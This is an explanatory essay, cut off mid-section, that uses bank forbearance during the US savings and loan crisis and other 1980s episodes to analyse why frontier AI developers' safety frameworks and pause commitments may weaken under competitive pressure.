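# Why AI safety commitments weaken under competitive and crisis pressure: lessons from bank supervisors who relaxed their rules

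## Bank capital, forbearance and AI safety frameworks

Forbearance, a term that comes mostly from banking, is a supervisor's decision to relax a rule or not enforce it when a firm has broken it or is about to. Bank supervisors, the public agencies that inspect banks and can restrict or close them, set minimum standards for how much loss a bank must be able to absorb. In several crises they lowered those standards when enforcing them would have shut banks down, notably in the United States in the 1980s and in Japan in the 1990s. The American case, the savings and loan crisis, cost taxpayers more than $100 billion.

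Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, have published similar rules for themselves. The rules list dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards developers must add, or whether they must stop, if a model has them. Some of these commitments have already weakened. Banking is a useful comparison because its failures are old enough for people to have added up the losses, which nobody can yet do for AI.

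### A bank that has lost its capital

A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts. If a bank has assets of 100, mostly loans, and owes depositors 97, its capital is 3. The loans can lose 3 in value before anyone but the owners is worse off. Any further loss falls on the depositors or, in most rich countries, on a public deposit insurer that has promised to repay them. If the loans lose 5, the assets are worth 95 but the bank still owes depositors 97, so it is insolvent by 2.

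The bank's published accounts may not show that it is insolvent. *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (Kane, 1989) distinguishes economic insolvency, which depends on the market value of assets and debts, from legal insolvency, which depends on what officials choose to recognise. Accountants often carry a loan at its historical cost, and regulators can let a bank delay recording losses even longer. The bank in the example can therefore keep reporting capital of 3 when the true figure is minus 2.

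Suppose its managers now find a bet that gains 10 with probability 0.4 and loses 10 with probability 0.6. On average the bet loses 2.

| | Before the loss | After the loss of 5 | Bet wins | Bet fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 105 | 85 |
| Deposits | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Capital | 3 | −2 | 8 | −12 |
| Owners receive | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

If the supervisor closes the bank at once, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 2. If the bank stays open and bets, the owners expect to get 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, and the insurer expects to pay 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. Of the insurer's extra 5.2, 3.2 goes to the owners and the other 2 is the bet's expected loss. Economists call it gambling for resurrection when owners take bets with a negative expected value because they keep the gains and others bear the losses. A bet at even odds would lose nothing on average, but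 it would still raise the insurer's expected payment from 2 to 6.

The temptation also starts before insolvency. With capital of 3 intact, the owners would expect 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 from the same bet, more than the 3 they already have. With capital of 7, they would expect 6.8 and turn it down. A minimum capital rule therefore provides a cushion against losses and keeps enough of the owners' own money at stake that they dislike bad bets.

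Kane notes that creditors and guarantors usually insist on contracts that let them call in their money or take over an insolvent borrower unless the owners promptly put in new capital. Insured bank depositors have little reason to do this, since they get their money back either way. Action against an insolvent bank therefore depends on the insurer and the supervisor.

### Why a supervisor waits

Closing the bank costs the insurer 2 and leaving it open costs 7.2, so closing it is clearly better for the insurer. But the official who decides isn't the insurer, and doesn't feel the two costs equally. Closing a bank today produces an immediate loss that can be traced to the official, while the loss from waiting comes later, perhaps under a successor.

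Say that the official bears the whole cost of closing the bank now but only a share *q* of the later cost. Waiting is then the more attractive choice whenever

7.2 × *q* < 2, that is, when *q* is below 2/7.2, or about 0.28.

If an official estimates a one-in-four chance of still being in the job when the consequences of waiting arrive, *q* is about 0.25 and the official waits.

Waiting also makes the next decision harder. If the bet fails, the bank is insolvent by 12, and a bet of 10 can no longer rescue it. If the owners then bet 20 at the same odds, the insurer's expected cost is 0.6 × 32 = 19.2. Closing the bank now costs 12, so the official waits whenever *q* is below 12/19.2, or about 0.63. An official with a *q* of one half would have closed the bank at the start but will now leave it open. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on these particular values. An official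 has more to gain by not being the one who reveals a hidden loss when that loss is bigger.

Short tenure is the obvious reason *q* would be low. Kane argues that officials with short horizons, hoping to leave for a better job with their reputations intact, relax capital requirements exactly when the insurance fund most needs them enforced. In Ohio, for example, state examiners discovered in 1980 that Home State Savings Bank was too heavily exposed to a single securities firm. They recommended strong and immediate action while the losses were still small, but successive heads of the state agency settled for nonbinding agreements, approved new branches and left the problem to their successors. Home State failed in 1985, largely because of $145 million in losses from its dealings with the securities firm, and the state's deposit insurance fund failed with it.

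Fear of blame adds to this pressure. Once officials have kept bad news quiet for a while, Kane writes, they care more about avoiding bad press than about doing the job well, since disclosure would now expose their own delay as well as the bank's losses.

*Elections, political competition and bank failure* (Liu and Ngo, 2014) found that US banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. The dates of these elections vary by state and don't depend on any bank's troubles, which makes the effect of political pressure easier to measure. The drop was roughly twice as large where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the state legislature. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) found that failures of large private banks in 21 emerging markets were also delayed before elections. Neither study identifies who pressured whom, but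 individual cases sometimes do. When the federal deposit insurer tried to seize AmTrust, a Cleveland lender, in January 2009, a congressman and the city's mayor intervened, and according to Liu and Ngo, the closure came 11 months late. The failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion, but it is unclear how much of that the delay added.

An insurer without funds is a somewhat different problem, because raising *q* does not help an official who can't pay the 2. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, points out that the federal fund that insured American savings and loan associations lacked the money to cover their losses in the early 1980s, and that neither the President nor Congress would supply it. The fund's officials could not have closed large numbers of insolvent lenders even if they had wanted to.

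### A promise that its maker will want to break

Before any bank is in trouble, a supervisor does best to announce a strict rule. Owners who expect to lose their bank as soon as its capital runs out have good reason to add capital early and avoid large bets. Once the capital has run out, it is too late to deter those owners, and the supervisor considers only the costs still to come. The rule that was best to announce is then no longer the one the supervisor prefers to apply, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

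The idea goes back to Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Their simplest example is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If the government could be trusted never to build dams and levees there, rational people would stay away. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, it will make sense to protect them. So people build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

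Nobody in the flood plain story is selfish or short-sighted, and Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that myopia isn't the cause. An official with a low *q* also ends up breaking the promise, but because of a conflict of interest with the public. Longer terms of office and personal accountability might raise *q*, but they would do nothing about the flood plain, where even a conscientious official still builds the levee.

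Acharya and Yorulmazer, in *Too many to fail*, model a regulator who does what is best at each moment. When one or two banks fail, healthy banks can buy them. When many fail at once, there are too few buyers, and the regulator does better to rescue some of them. Banks can anticipate this, so they have a reason to take the same risks as other banks, so that if they fail, they fail together. A law against rescues may not help. Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* argues that legislators facing a financial collapse will repeal the ban, and that a promise of no bailouts becomes believable only if a bank can fail without causing an economic disaster.

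Expected leniency also changes what banks do while there is still time to repair the damage. *Bank capital forbearance and serial gambling* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2020) analyses a supervisor who first asks weak banks to raise capital privately and can then inject public money into those that don't, taking control away from the owners. If banks doubt that threat, fewer of them raise capital. A reluctant supervisor therefore intervenes in more banks than a determined one would, and still leaves more of them short of capital. The problem is worse if public money can run out, because each bank that holds back uses up some of the supervisor's capacity to intervene. This makes it safer for the next bank to hold back, and all of them can end up not raising capital.

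In the model of Martynova and colleagues, a large backstop, meaning money committed in advance to cover the losses that strict supervision will reveal, makes the threat to intervene credible, so more banks raise their own capital. This runs against the common worry that a large backstop encourages recklessness. The result depends on the assumption that owners dislike losing control to the state, and a backstop that left them in charge would have a different effect.

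### Lowering standards because a rival has

Supervisors can also relax standards when no bank is in trouble. Suppose two countries' banks compete for the same borrowers, and each country's supervisor chooses a strict or a lax capital rule. A lax rule lets a bank lend more on the same capital, so it takes business from the other country's banks, and part of the damage from any later failure falls abroad. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the outcome's value to supervisor A, then to supervisor B.

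| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better with lax rules whether B is strict (4 against 3) or lax (2 against 1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both were strict. In this competition in laxity, rule-makers or firms lower their standards because their rivals have lower ones.

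Competition between supervisors is a separate cause from the ones above. A supervisor with no rivals can still have a low *q*, and two supervisors who bear every future cost of their own decisions can still end up in the bottom right corner. The usual remedy, a common rule that neither side can leave, is also different. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006) show formally in *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* that competing regulators set standards too low, and that a joint regulator can correct this but would impose one standard on countries that may need different ones.

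The result depends on the payoffs, though, and these can differ from case to case. *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks* starts from the fact that several countries have set capital standards above the internationally agreed minimum. In its model, the standard affects the quality of the banks in each country, and governments acting separately can set higher standards than they would have chosen together. Two AI companies deciding how long to test a model before release face the payoffs in the table above only if customers reward speed more than they punish accidents. That is plausible, but it needs evidence in each case.

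### The case for leniency

Some forbearance is good policy. A bank can be illiquid, or short of cash, and still own assets worth more than its debts. This can happen because loans take years to be repaid, while depositors can withdraw their money at any time. If a false rumour starts a run on such a bank, closing it destroys a sound business, while a central bank loan and accurate information will end the panic. Under pressure, though, it is hard to tell an illiquid bank from an insolvent one. Kane warns that central bank lending can keep all but the most deeply insolvent banks paying their debts as they fall due. An official who asks only whether a bank can pay today can therefore go on calling it solvent more or less at will.

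*Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007), a Bank of England working paper, explains why closing many banks at once creates a further cost. Each failure adds to the assets for sale and removes a potential buyer. Prices then depend on how much cash the surviving banks have rather than on what the loans would eventually repay. If enough banks fail, some assets go to buyers who are worse at managing them.

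Closing a weak bank can also hurt other banks. Depositors can't inspect a bank's loans, so they rely on the supervisor to keep bad banks out. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, show that when a supervisor closes one bank, depositors may decide the supervisor is poor at screening and withdraw from other banks it oversees, even those with no dealings with the failed bank. Secretly keeping the weak bank open can then be better for society. They point to Britain, where depositors ran on Northern Rock after the Bank of England announced its support, while two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, received secret support and suffered no such run.

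Morrison and White explain that this argument applies only under narrow conditions. Secret leniency helps only a supervisor with a middling reputation, because a highly regarded one can close a bank without starting a panic, and a very poor one is licensing banks that aren't worth saving. People who expect secret rescues also become less willing to deposit their money. The model assumes that deposits are uninsured, so it applies better to large corporate deposits than to ordinary savings accounts.

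The earlier example gives a rough idea of how large these side effects must be to justify waiting. If closing the bank does damage *c* elsewhere, an official who counts every cost in full puts the cost of closing now at 2 + *c*. Waiting costs 7.2 + 0.6*c*, because the bet fails six times in ten and the bank then closes anyway. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if *c* exceeds 13, which is more than four times the bank's original capital. The threshold would be 5.2 if waiting always avoided the damage. A real panic could do that much harm, but an official who cites financial stability to keep one small lender open needs strong evidence that closing it would.

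### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and pause commitments

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve companies that have published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Companies first published them voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still defines its own thresholds and usually judges the test results itself. OpenAI's framework, for instance, leaves the final decision on a release to its chief executive or a delegate, who may accept any remaining risk.

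A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that, once a model reaches it, calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's has been the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels: "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them during development too. A threshold serves the same purpose as a bank's minimum capital ratio but is less precise. An accountant can calculate a capital ratio (and manipulate it), whereas most thresholds are descriptions, and somebody has to decide whether a model fits them.

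A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Microsoft's framework, for example, commits the company to pause both development and release if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Anthropic has dropped its policy's earlier promise to pause training. Pausing is the nearest thing in AI to closing a bank, because the company immediately loses revenue and falls behind its rivals to prevent a harm that might not have happened otherwise.

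### Four questions for every case

Organisations revise their rules all the time. A change counts as forbearance only if some firm was near the limit when it was made, so the evidence has to include the timing.

In banking, the power to relax a rule may lie with a supervisor, a legislature or an accounting board. In AI, it often lies with the developer itself, like a bank that sets its own capital requirement. Identifying who holds this power shows whose share of the later harm matters.

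If the people who relaxed a rule cited what rivals were doing, that points to competition in laxity. If they cited panic or falling prices, they were making the case for leniency, and their decision has to meet the conditions for it. Stated reasons are not always the real ones, so it helps to know what the same people said before the rule began to constrain them.

The outcome of relaxing a rule for a bank includes whether the bank recovered, what it did with the extra time, and how the final loss compares with the cost of acting at once. The record for AI developers is shorter, and mostly covers what the company trained or released next and which safeguards it had in place at the time.

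## The US savings and loan crisis, 1980 to 1989

Savings and loan associations, or S&Ls, took in savings and lent the money to home buyers. In 1980 the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured the deposits of about 4,000 S&Ls, which together held $604 billion in assets. The FSLIC was an arm of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also licensed S&Ls and set their capital requirement. The Bank Board therefore decided when an S&L had too little capital, and if it closed one, its own insurance fund had to pay.

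### Why rising interest rates made S&Ls insolvent

White's *The Savings and Loan Debacle* traces the trouble to the 1930s, when federal policy steered S&Ls into fixed-rate mortgages lasting 20 to 30 years, which they funded with deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice. Suppose an S&L has lent 100 at 8% and owes depositors 97. If market interest rates rise to 10%, it has to pay about 9.7 a year to keep its depositors but still collects only 8. Its published capital of 3 shrinks by 1.7 a year and lasts less than two years.

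The mortgages lose market value immediately. A buyer who can earn 10% elsewhere will pay only about 80 for a long loan that yields 8 a year. At market value the S&L is insolvent by 17, while its accounts still show capital of 3.

From 1966 the government protected S&Ls by capping the interest they could pay depositors. That worked until savers could earn more elsewhere. According to White, money market funds, which paid market rates, grew from $3.3 billion at the end of 1977 to $236 billion five years later. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation, and the rate on three-month government debt reached 16.3% in May 1981. Together, S&Ls lost $4.6 billion that year and $4.1 billion the next.

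Most of the industry was probably insolvent at market values even before interest rates peaked. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, found that 996 S&Ls, about a quarter of the total, already failed the existing capital standard at the end of 1979. They revalued 952 of these at market prices and found only 55 solvent. The losses were so large that DeGennaro and Thomson thought many S&Ls that met the standard must be insolvent too.

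The FSLIC could not afford to close the insolvent S&Ls. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, the main official history, counts 415 S&Ls that were insolvent on their own books at the end of 1982, excluding goodwill and similar entries. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund had only $6.3 billion. The shortfall was larger at market values. Thomson reports that Edward Kane put the fund's deficit at $100 billion as early as 1982, and that Richard Pratt, who chaired the Bank Board that year, gave Congress the same figure in 1990.

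Congress could have filled the gap, but the Reagan administration firmly opposed spending cash on it. The Treasury and the White House budget office urged the Bank Board to use promissory notes and forbearance, which did not immediately add to the federal deficit. Many officials believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Roger Mehle, an assistant Treasury secretary, argued that S&Ls had no serious problem because their income arrived in cash while most of their interest costs were credited to savers' accounts. He testified for a failed S&L that was suing the Bank Board.

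### How the Bank Board relaxed its rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | Required capital falls from 5% to 4% of insured deposits |
| September 1981 | S&Ls may count "income capital certificates" as capital |
| September 1981 | S&Ls may spread losses on the loans they sell over ten years |
| January 1982 | Required capital falls from 4% to 3% |
| July 1982 | S&Ls may write off goodwill over up to 40 years instead of ten |
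| November 1982 | S&Ls may count increases in the appraised value of their premises |

Congress made the two cuts in required capital possible. A 1980 law replaced the fixed 5% minimum with a range of 3% to 6%, and the Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 removed the range and let the regulator set the minimum.

Two older rules weakened the requirement further. An S&L calculated its required capital from its average deposits over five years, so a fast-growing firm needed less than it would have if the rule had used current deposits. If deposits had risen in equal yearly steps from $20 million to $100 million, the average was $60 million, and a 3 percent requirement came to $1.8 million instead of $3 million. New S&Ls also had 20 years to build up to the full percentage. According to the FDIC, the founders of a new S&L could put in $2 million and have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first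 year, or about 15 cents of capital for every $100 of assets.

Most of the other changes belonged to a special set of "regulatory accounting principles", which were more lenient than the ones ordinary companies used. For example, a weak S&L could issue an income capital certificate to the FSLIC, which usually paid with its own promissory note. The S&L recorded the note as an asset and the certificate as capital, so its reported capital went up although nobody had put in any cash.

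Under the rule on deferred losses, an S&L that sold a $100 mortgage for $80 could report a loss of only $2 in the first year and carry the other $18 on its books as an asset. The rule on appraised equity let S&Ls value their office buildings, which had mostly gained value, at current prices while still valuing their mortgages, which had lost value, at old prices.

The Bank Board switched to ordinary accounting where that was the more lenient of the two, as it did in July 1982 for goodwill, which a company records when it buys another firm for more than the value of that firm's identifiable assets minus its debts. The Bank Board wanted healthy S&Ls to take over insolvent ones without asking the FSLIC to cover the full shortfall, so it let them count this "supervisory goodwill" towards their capital requirement. In the example below, a healthy S&L pays nothing for an insolvent one whose mortgages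 have fallen in value from 100 to 80.

| | Healthy buyer | Insolvent S&L | Merged firm as reported | Merged firm without goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at market value | 100 | 80 | 180 | 180 |
| Goodwill | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Deposits | 94 | 100 | 194 | 194 |
| Capital | 6 | −20 | 6 | −14 |
| Required capital (3% of deposits) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The merged firm meets the rule, yet its debts exceed its real assets by 14. The merger has also used up the buyer's cushion.

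The new rule also raised reported profits. The merged firm had marked the mortgages down by 20 but expected borrowers to repay them in full, so it added the 20 back to its income, usually over about ten years, or 2 a year. Before July 1982 it also had to write off the goodwill over ten years, which cancelled out this income. Under the new rule it wrote off only 0.5 a year, so for a decade it reported an extra profit of 1.5 a year that it had not earned. Goodwill in the industry rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983. By then it made up two-thirds of the capital S&Ls reported to the regulator.

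These accounts also limited the Bank Board's ability to act, because it based its enforcement on reported capital. At the end of 1984, 695 S&Ls with $360 billion in assets were insolvent if goodwill was not counted. Only 71, with $15 billion in assets, were insolvent by the regulatory accounts.

### The insolvent S&Ls that stayed open

The table combines the FDIC's figures for insolvent S&Ls still open at the end of each year with those for failures during the year. "Insolvent" means that an S&L's debts exceeded its assets on its books after removing goodwill and similar entries.

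| Year | Insolvent S&Ls still open | Their assets ($ billion) | Failures | Estimated cost of failures ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 1981 | 112 | 28.5 | 34 | 1.9 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220.0 | 73 | 1.5 |
| 1983 | 515 | 284.6 | 51 | 0.4 |
| 1984 | 695 | 360.2 | 26 | 0.9 |
| 1985 | 705 | 358.3 | 54 | 7.4 |
| 1986 | 672 | 343.1 | 65 | 9.1 |
| 1987 | 672 | 353.8 | 59 | 5.7 |
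| 1988 | 508 | 297.3 | 190 | 46.7 |

In 1984 fewer S&Ls failed than in any year since 1980, although the number of insolvent ones had grown by more than a third. The cost of failures also rose, from about 7 cents per dollar of the failed firms' assets in 1982 to about 48 cents in 1988. Officials probably dealt with the easier cases first, which may explain some of that rise.

Interest rates fell sharply after 1982, as the officials had hoped, and many traditional S&Ls became profitable again. But hundreds of insolvent firms were free to grow. The industry's assets increased by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. Empire Savings, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984.

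S&Ls gambled for resurrection by lending much of the new money to property developers, and they structured the loans in a way that hid the risk. In one of the FDIC's examples, a developer asks for $1 million for two years. The S&L adds its $40,000 fee and all $240,000 of the interest to the loan, lends $1.28 million and pays itself the fee and interest from that sum. The developer can't miss an interest payment for two years, which delays any sign that the loan is bad, and the S&L can book the fee as income at once. For the fastest-growing S&Ls, loan fees made up substantially all of net income in 1983 and 1984.

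Kane called insolvent S&Ls that stayed open "zombies", because only the government's guarantee kept them in business. He argued that they hurt healthy firms by offering savers higher rates, and charging borrowers lower rates, than a solvent lender could afford. In Texas, where the problem was worst, even well-capitalised banks and S&Ls had to pay about half a percentage point extra on deposits by 1987. The premium peaked in the middle of that year and then shrank as regulators dealt with the worst zombies. By the end of 1989, deposits cost Texan banks only 0.08 percentage points more than banks elsewhere.

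### What the crisis cost, and how much of that was due to delay

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the total cost of the crisis at $160.1 billion in its *Financial Audit* (1996). Of this, $87.9 billion was the cost of the 747 S&Ls that a new agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, closed from 1989 onwards. The FSLIC's costs from the start of 1986 made up another $64.7 billion, and tax breaks for firms that took over failed S&Ls made up the remaining $7.5 billion. Taxpayers paid $132.1 billion, and the industry and other private sources paid the rest.

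The total leaves out interest on the money the government borrowed, since adding interest to the sum borrowed would count the same cost twice. It also leaves out the cost of lawsuits over goodwill. Curry and Shibut later revised the figure down to $152.9 billion in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, partly because a recovering property market raised the price of the failed firms' assets.

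Delay does not account for the whole difference between the $25 billion that closure would have cost in early 1983 and the larger figure. The larger figure includes S&Ls that were still solvent in 1983 or didn't yet exist, and a dollar was worth less in 1990 than in 1983. DeGennaro and Thomson made a fairer comparison by following one group of firms, the 952 S&Ls that had failed the capital standard at the end of 1979 and had neither closed nor merged during 1980. They estimated the market value of each firm's assets and debts by comparing the interest rates on them with current market rates. Including legal and administrative expenses, they estimated that closing every insolvent firm in the group in 1980 would have cost $8.4 billion.

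By July 1992 the authorities had closed 361 of these S&Ls as independent firms, at a cost of $49.7 billion. Discounted to 1980 at the interest rate on government debt, that comes to $20.3 billion, about two and a half times the cost of prompt closure. Less favourable assumptions about how long the mortgages would last raised that cost to at most $14.7 billion, still well below the cost of waiting.

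The estimate is conservative in that it leaves out firms that merged into S&Ls that later failed, as well as weak firms still open in 1992. But it values everything at the end of 1979, before interest rates peaked, so a supervisor acting in 1981 or 1982 would have faced a larger bill. About two-fifths of the 952 survived, alone or inside another firm that was still operating. The government gained little from the survivors, because their owners kept the profits while the insurer paid for the failures. The comparison is still strong evidence against waiting, because waiting was a gamble that interest rates would fall, and taxpayers lost even though rates fell.

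Other estimates of the cost of delay vary more. A Congressional Budget Office study by Philip Bartholomew looked at 1,130 S&Ls that failed between 1980 and 1991 and found that closing each one as soon as it became insolvent could have saved up to $66 billion in 1990 dollars. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that this estimate leaves out insolvent S&Ls that recovered, which regulators would also have had to close under that policy. George Benston and Mike Carhill concluded that leniency between 1985 and 1989 had saved taxpayers money, since many troubled S&Ls did not take excessive risks.

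Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, used the same data and disagreed. They treated the insurer as an unpaid shareholder in every insolvent S&L and charged 20% a year for the capital it was in effect supplying. On that basis, the cost of waiting rose on average, though not every year. Between 1986 and 1989, 747 insolvent firms recovered while 685 others became insolvent. The disagreement depends heavily on the 20% charge and on the cost of selling a failed firm's assets. It also concerns only the later years. White thinks most of the damage came from loans made between 1983 and 1985, so there may have been less left to save in the years Kane and Yu studied.

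### The officials and the politicians

Kane and Yu point out that accounting rules that hid an S&L's losses also hid those of its insurer, the FSLIC. The FSLIC could report reserves of $6.3 billion in 1982 because it did not have to record what it would owe when the insolvent S&Ls closed. Kane and Yu argue that hiding the losses protected the reputations and careers of the officials in charge.

The delay alone can't prove them right, because the FSLIC's lack of cash is enough to explain it. The accounting changes are better evidence, since a lack of cash doesn't explain why the Bank Board made insolvent firms look healthy. But officials may have wanted only to avoid a panic, and the FDIC says the administration was afraid of alarming the public.

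The Bank Board began to tighten its rules in late 1984 under Edwin Gray, who succeeded Pratt. It limited growth, raised capital standards and, in January 1985, capped S&Ls' direct investments, such as property, at 10% of assets unless they had permission for more. The industry, the administration and key members of Congress fought these efforts.

Lincoln Savings, a California S&L controlled by the property developer Charles Keating, is the best-known case. Examiners in San Francisco found that Lincoln had exceeded the limit on direct investments by about $600 million. In April 1987 four US senators met Gray to discuss Lincoln, and a week later they and a fifth senator met the San Francisco officials. Keating had raised about $1.3 million for the five senators' campaigns and causes. In May the San Francisco office recommended that the government take over Lincoln. Gray's term ended that summer,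 and the next chairman, Danny Wall, moved the case to Washington. The government seized Lincoln in April 1989, and the failure cost more than $2 billion.

The senators said they had only asked for fair treatment of a constituent, and it was Wall who overruled the examiners, so it is hard to say how much of the two-year delay was due to the meetings. But the examiners had found the problem and asked for action in time to avoid some of the loss. Wall also played down the wider crisis in 1988, a presidential election year. According to the FDIC, the crisis hardly came up in the campaign partly for this reason and partly because both parties were open to blame.

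### Deregulation, fraud and falling property prices

Other things went wrong besides forbearance. The laws of 1980 and 1982 let S&Ls make much riskier loans, including loans to developers for the full appraised value of a project, and raised the insured amount per account from $40,000 to $100,000. Some states went further, including California, which from 1983 let the S&Ls it licensed invest without limit in property, after many of its largest had switched to federal licences.

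White thinks that most of the federal deregulation was sensible and overdue, because S&Ls needed to depend less on fixed-rate mortgages, but that it was a mistake to weaken capital rules, accounting and inspection at the same time. An S&L with plenty of capital would have risked its owners' money when it used the powers deregulation gave it, whereas an insolvent one risked the insurer's. Deregulation and weaker oversight affected the same firms in the same years, so industry totals can't separate their effects.

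Fraud's share of the cost is easier to measure. Fraud received most of the press coverage, but Thomson cites research that attributes to it only about 10% of the cost of closing failed S&Ls.

The property bust explains much of where the losses fell. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, the same year Congress withdrew tax breaks for commercial property. At the end of 1987, Texas accounted for 62% of the losses at unprofitable S&Ls nationwide. Commercial banks in the region also suffered severe losses, so some S&Ls would have failed under any supervisor. But assets at Texas S&Ls had grown by 117% between 1982 and 1985, and much of that money paid for the buildings that later stood empty. Letting insolvent lenders grow therefore helped cause the bust.

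The best evidence that delay itself raised costs comes from differences between firms. James Barth and two colleagues found that the number of months an S&L had been insolvent was the most significant factor in what it cost to close. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the worst firms may also have been the hardest to sell and so stayed open longest. If Bartholomew's figure of $66 billion is right, delay accounted for roughly two-fifths of the final bill. That share is a rough estimate, but it is probably more accurate than attributing all or almost none of the bill to forbearance.

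### The 1989 law and the broken promises

In February 1989 President George Bush proposed using taxpayers' money, and Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act that August. The law abolished the Bank Board and the FSLIC, provided an initial $50 billion to close failed S&Ls, and raised capital requirements for S&Ls to the level required of banks. It also phased out supervisory goodwill over five years, which quickly pushed a number of S&Ls into insolvency or close to it. Congress added limits on supervisors' discretion in 1991.

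Firms had taken over insolvent S&Ls because the Bank Board promised that the goodwill would count as capital. Three of them sued. The government had seized two of the three for failing the new standard, and the third had survived by raising private capital. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the promises were contracts and that the government owed damages for breaking them. The government argued that an agency can't sign away Congress's power to change the law. Justice Souter wrote that the contracts left Congress free to change the law but required the government to pay for the resulting losses.

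A promise of leniency thus turned out to be more binding than the capital rule it had relaxed, because the buyers of failed S&Ls had contracts to sue on when Congress restored the rule. Taxpayers had no such contract when the Bank Board weakened it in 1982. Curry and Shibut report that 141 firms had sued by July 2000. Courts had by then awarded $983 million in six cases, including $909 million to Glendale Federal, a Californian firm, but the awards were still unpaid and mostly under appeal. Another 103 cases had yet to come to trial.

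## Forbearance that cost little: US savings banks, farm banks and lenders to developing countries

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured commercial banks and most mutual savings banks, also had weak banks in the 1980s. US authorities relaxed the rules for savings banks, for banks that had lent to farmers and energy producers, and for the country's largest banks, which had lent heavily to developing countries. Most of these banks survived, and the FDIC lost far less than the insurer of savings and loans.

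### Savings banks and net worth certificates

Mutual savings banks began in 1816 as charitable ventures for small savers. They had trustees instead of shareholders, and most were in the Northeast. Like S&Ls, they had put most of their money into long-term, fixed-rate mortgages and bonds. According to the FDIC's *The Mutual Savings Bank Crisis*, they lost nearly $3.3 billion between 1980 and 1982, more than 28% of the reserves they held at the end of 1980. Many had assets worth 25% to 30% less than they owed. Harry Keefe, who chaired an investment firm, warned in December 1980 that their failure would cost more than the $10 billion in the FDIC's fund.

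The FDIC first dealt with the savings banks that needed immediate rescue. Between November 1981 and October 1982, it paid stronger institutions to take over 11 savings banks with combined assets of nearly $15 billion, at a cost of about $1.8 billion, or 12% of those assets. It expected the first, the Greenwich Savings Bank in New York, to cost $465 million, more than all previous failures of insured banks combined.

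For the others, Congress created the net worth certificate in October 1982, despite the FDIC's reservations. Like an S&L's income capital certificate, it counted as capital, and the bank swapped it for a promissory note instead of cash. *Other Resolution Alternatives*, a guide to ways of handling failing banks, gives the example of a bank with assets of 1,000 and debts of 1,050. After swapping certificates worth 100 for a note, the bank has assets of 1,100 and can report capital of 50, although it is still insolvent by 50.

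S&Ls received net worth certificates too, as the GAO (the General Accounting Office) noted, so the accounting can't explain why savings banks did better.

The conditions were stricter, though. A savings bank could join only if its capital was 3% of assets or less and it had lost money in the previous two quarters for reasons other than mismanagement. It had to submit a business plan with a two-year budget and proposals for cutting expenses. It couldn't merge, convert to shareholder ownership or change its line of business without the FDIC's approval. The certificates covered only part of its recent losses, and once it was profitable, it had to spend a third of its net operating income on retiring them. The FDIC monitored the banks closely and did not let them try to recover through growth.

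Twenty-nine banks with about $40 billion in assets took part, and 22 of them returned to profit without further help. Rescuing the other seven cost less than $420 million by the FDIC's count, or about 4% of their assets. *Other Resolution Alternatives* puts the cost at about $480 million. Two of the 22, Seamen's and Dollar–Dry Dock, failed in 1990 and 1992, which cost another $546 million. The FDIC attributes these failures to what the banks did after leaving the programme.

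Even with those two included, the bill was only about $1 billion. At the 12% that the FDIC had paid in the earlier takeovers, dealing with all 29 banks at once would have cost about $4.8 billion. That comparison overstates the programme's savings, because interest rates had dropped sharply by the time it began, and the banks in the earlier takeovers may have been in worse shape. But the takeovers also had later costs. Buffalo Savings Bank, which took over three failing New York savings banks and renamed itself Goldome, failed in 1991 at a cost of $848 million.

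### Banks that had lent to farmers and energy producers

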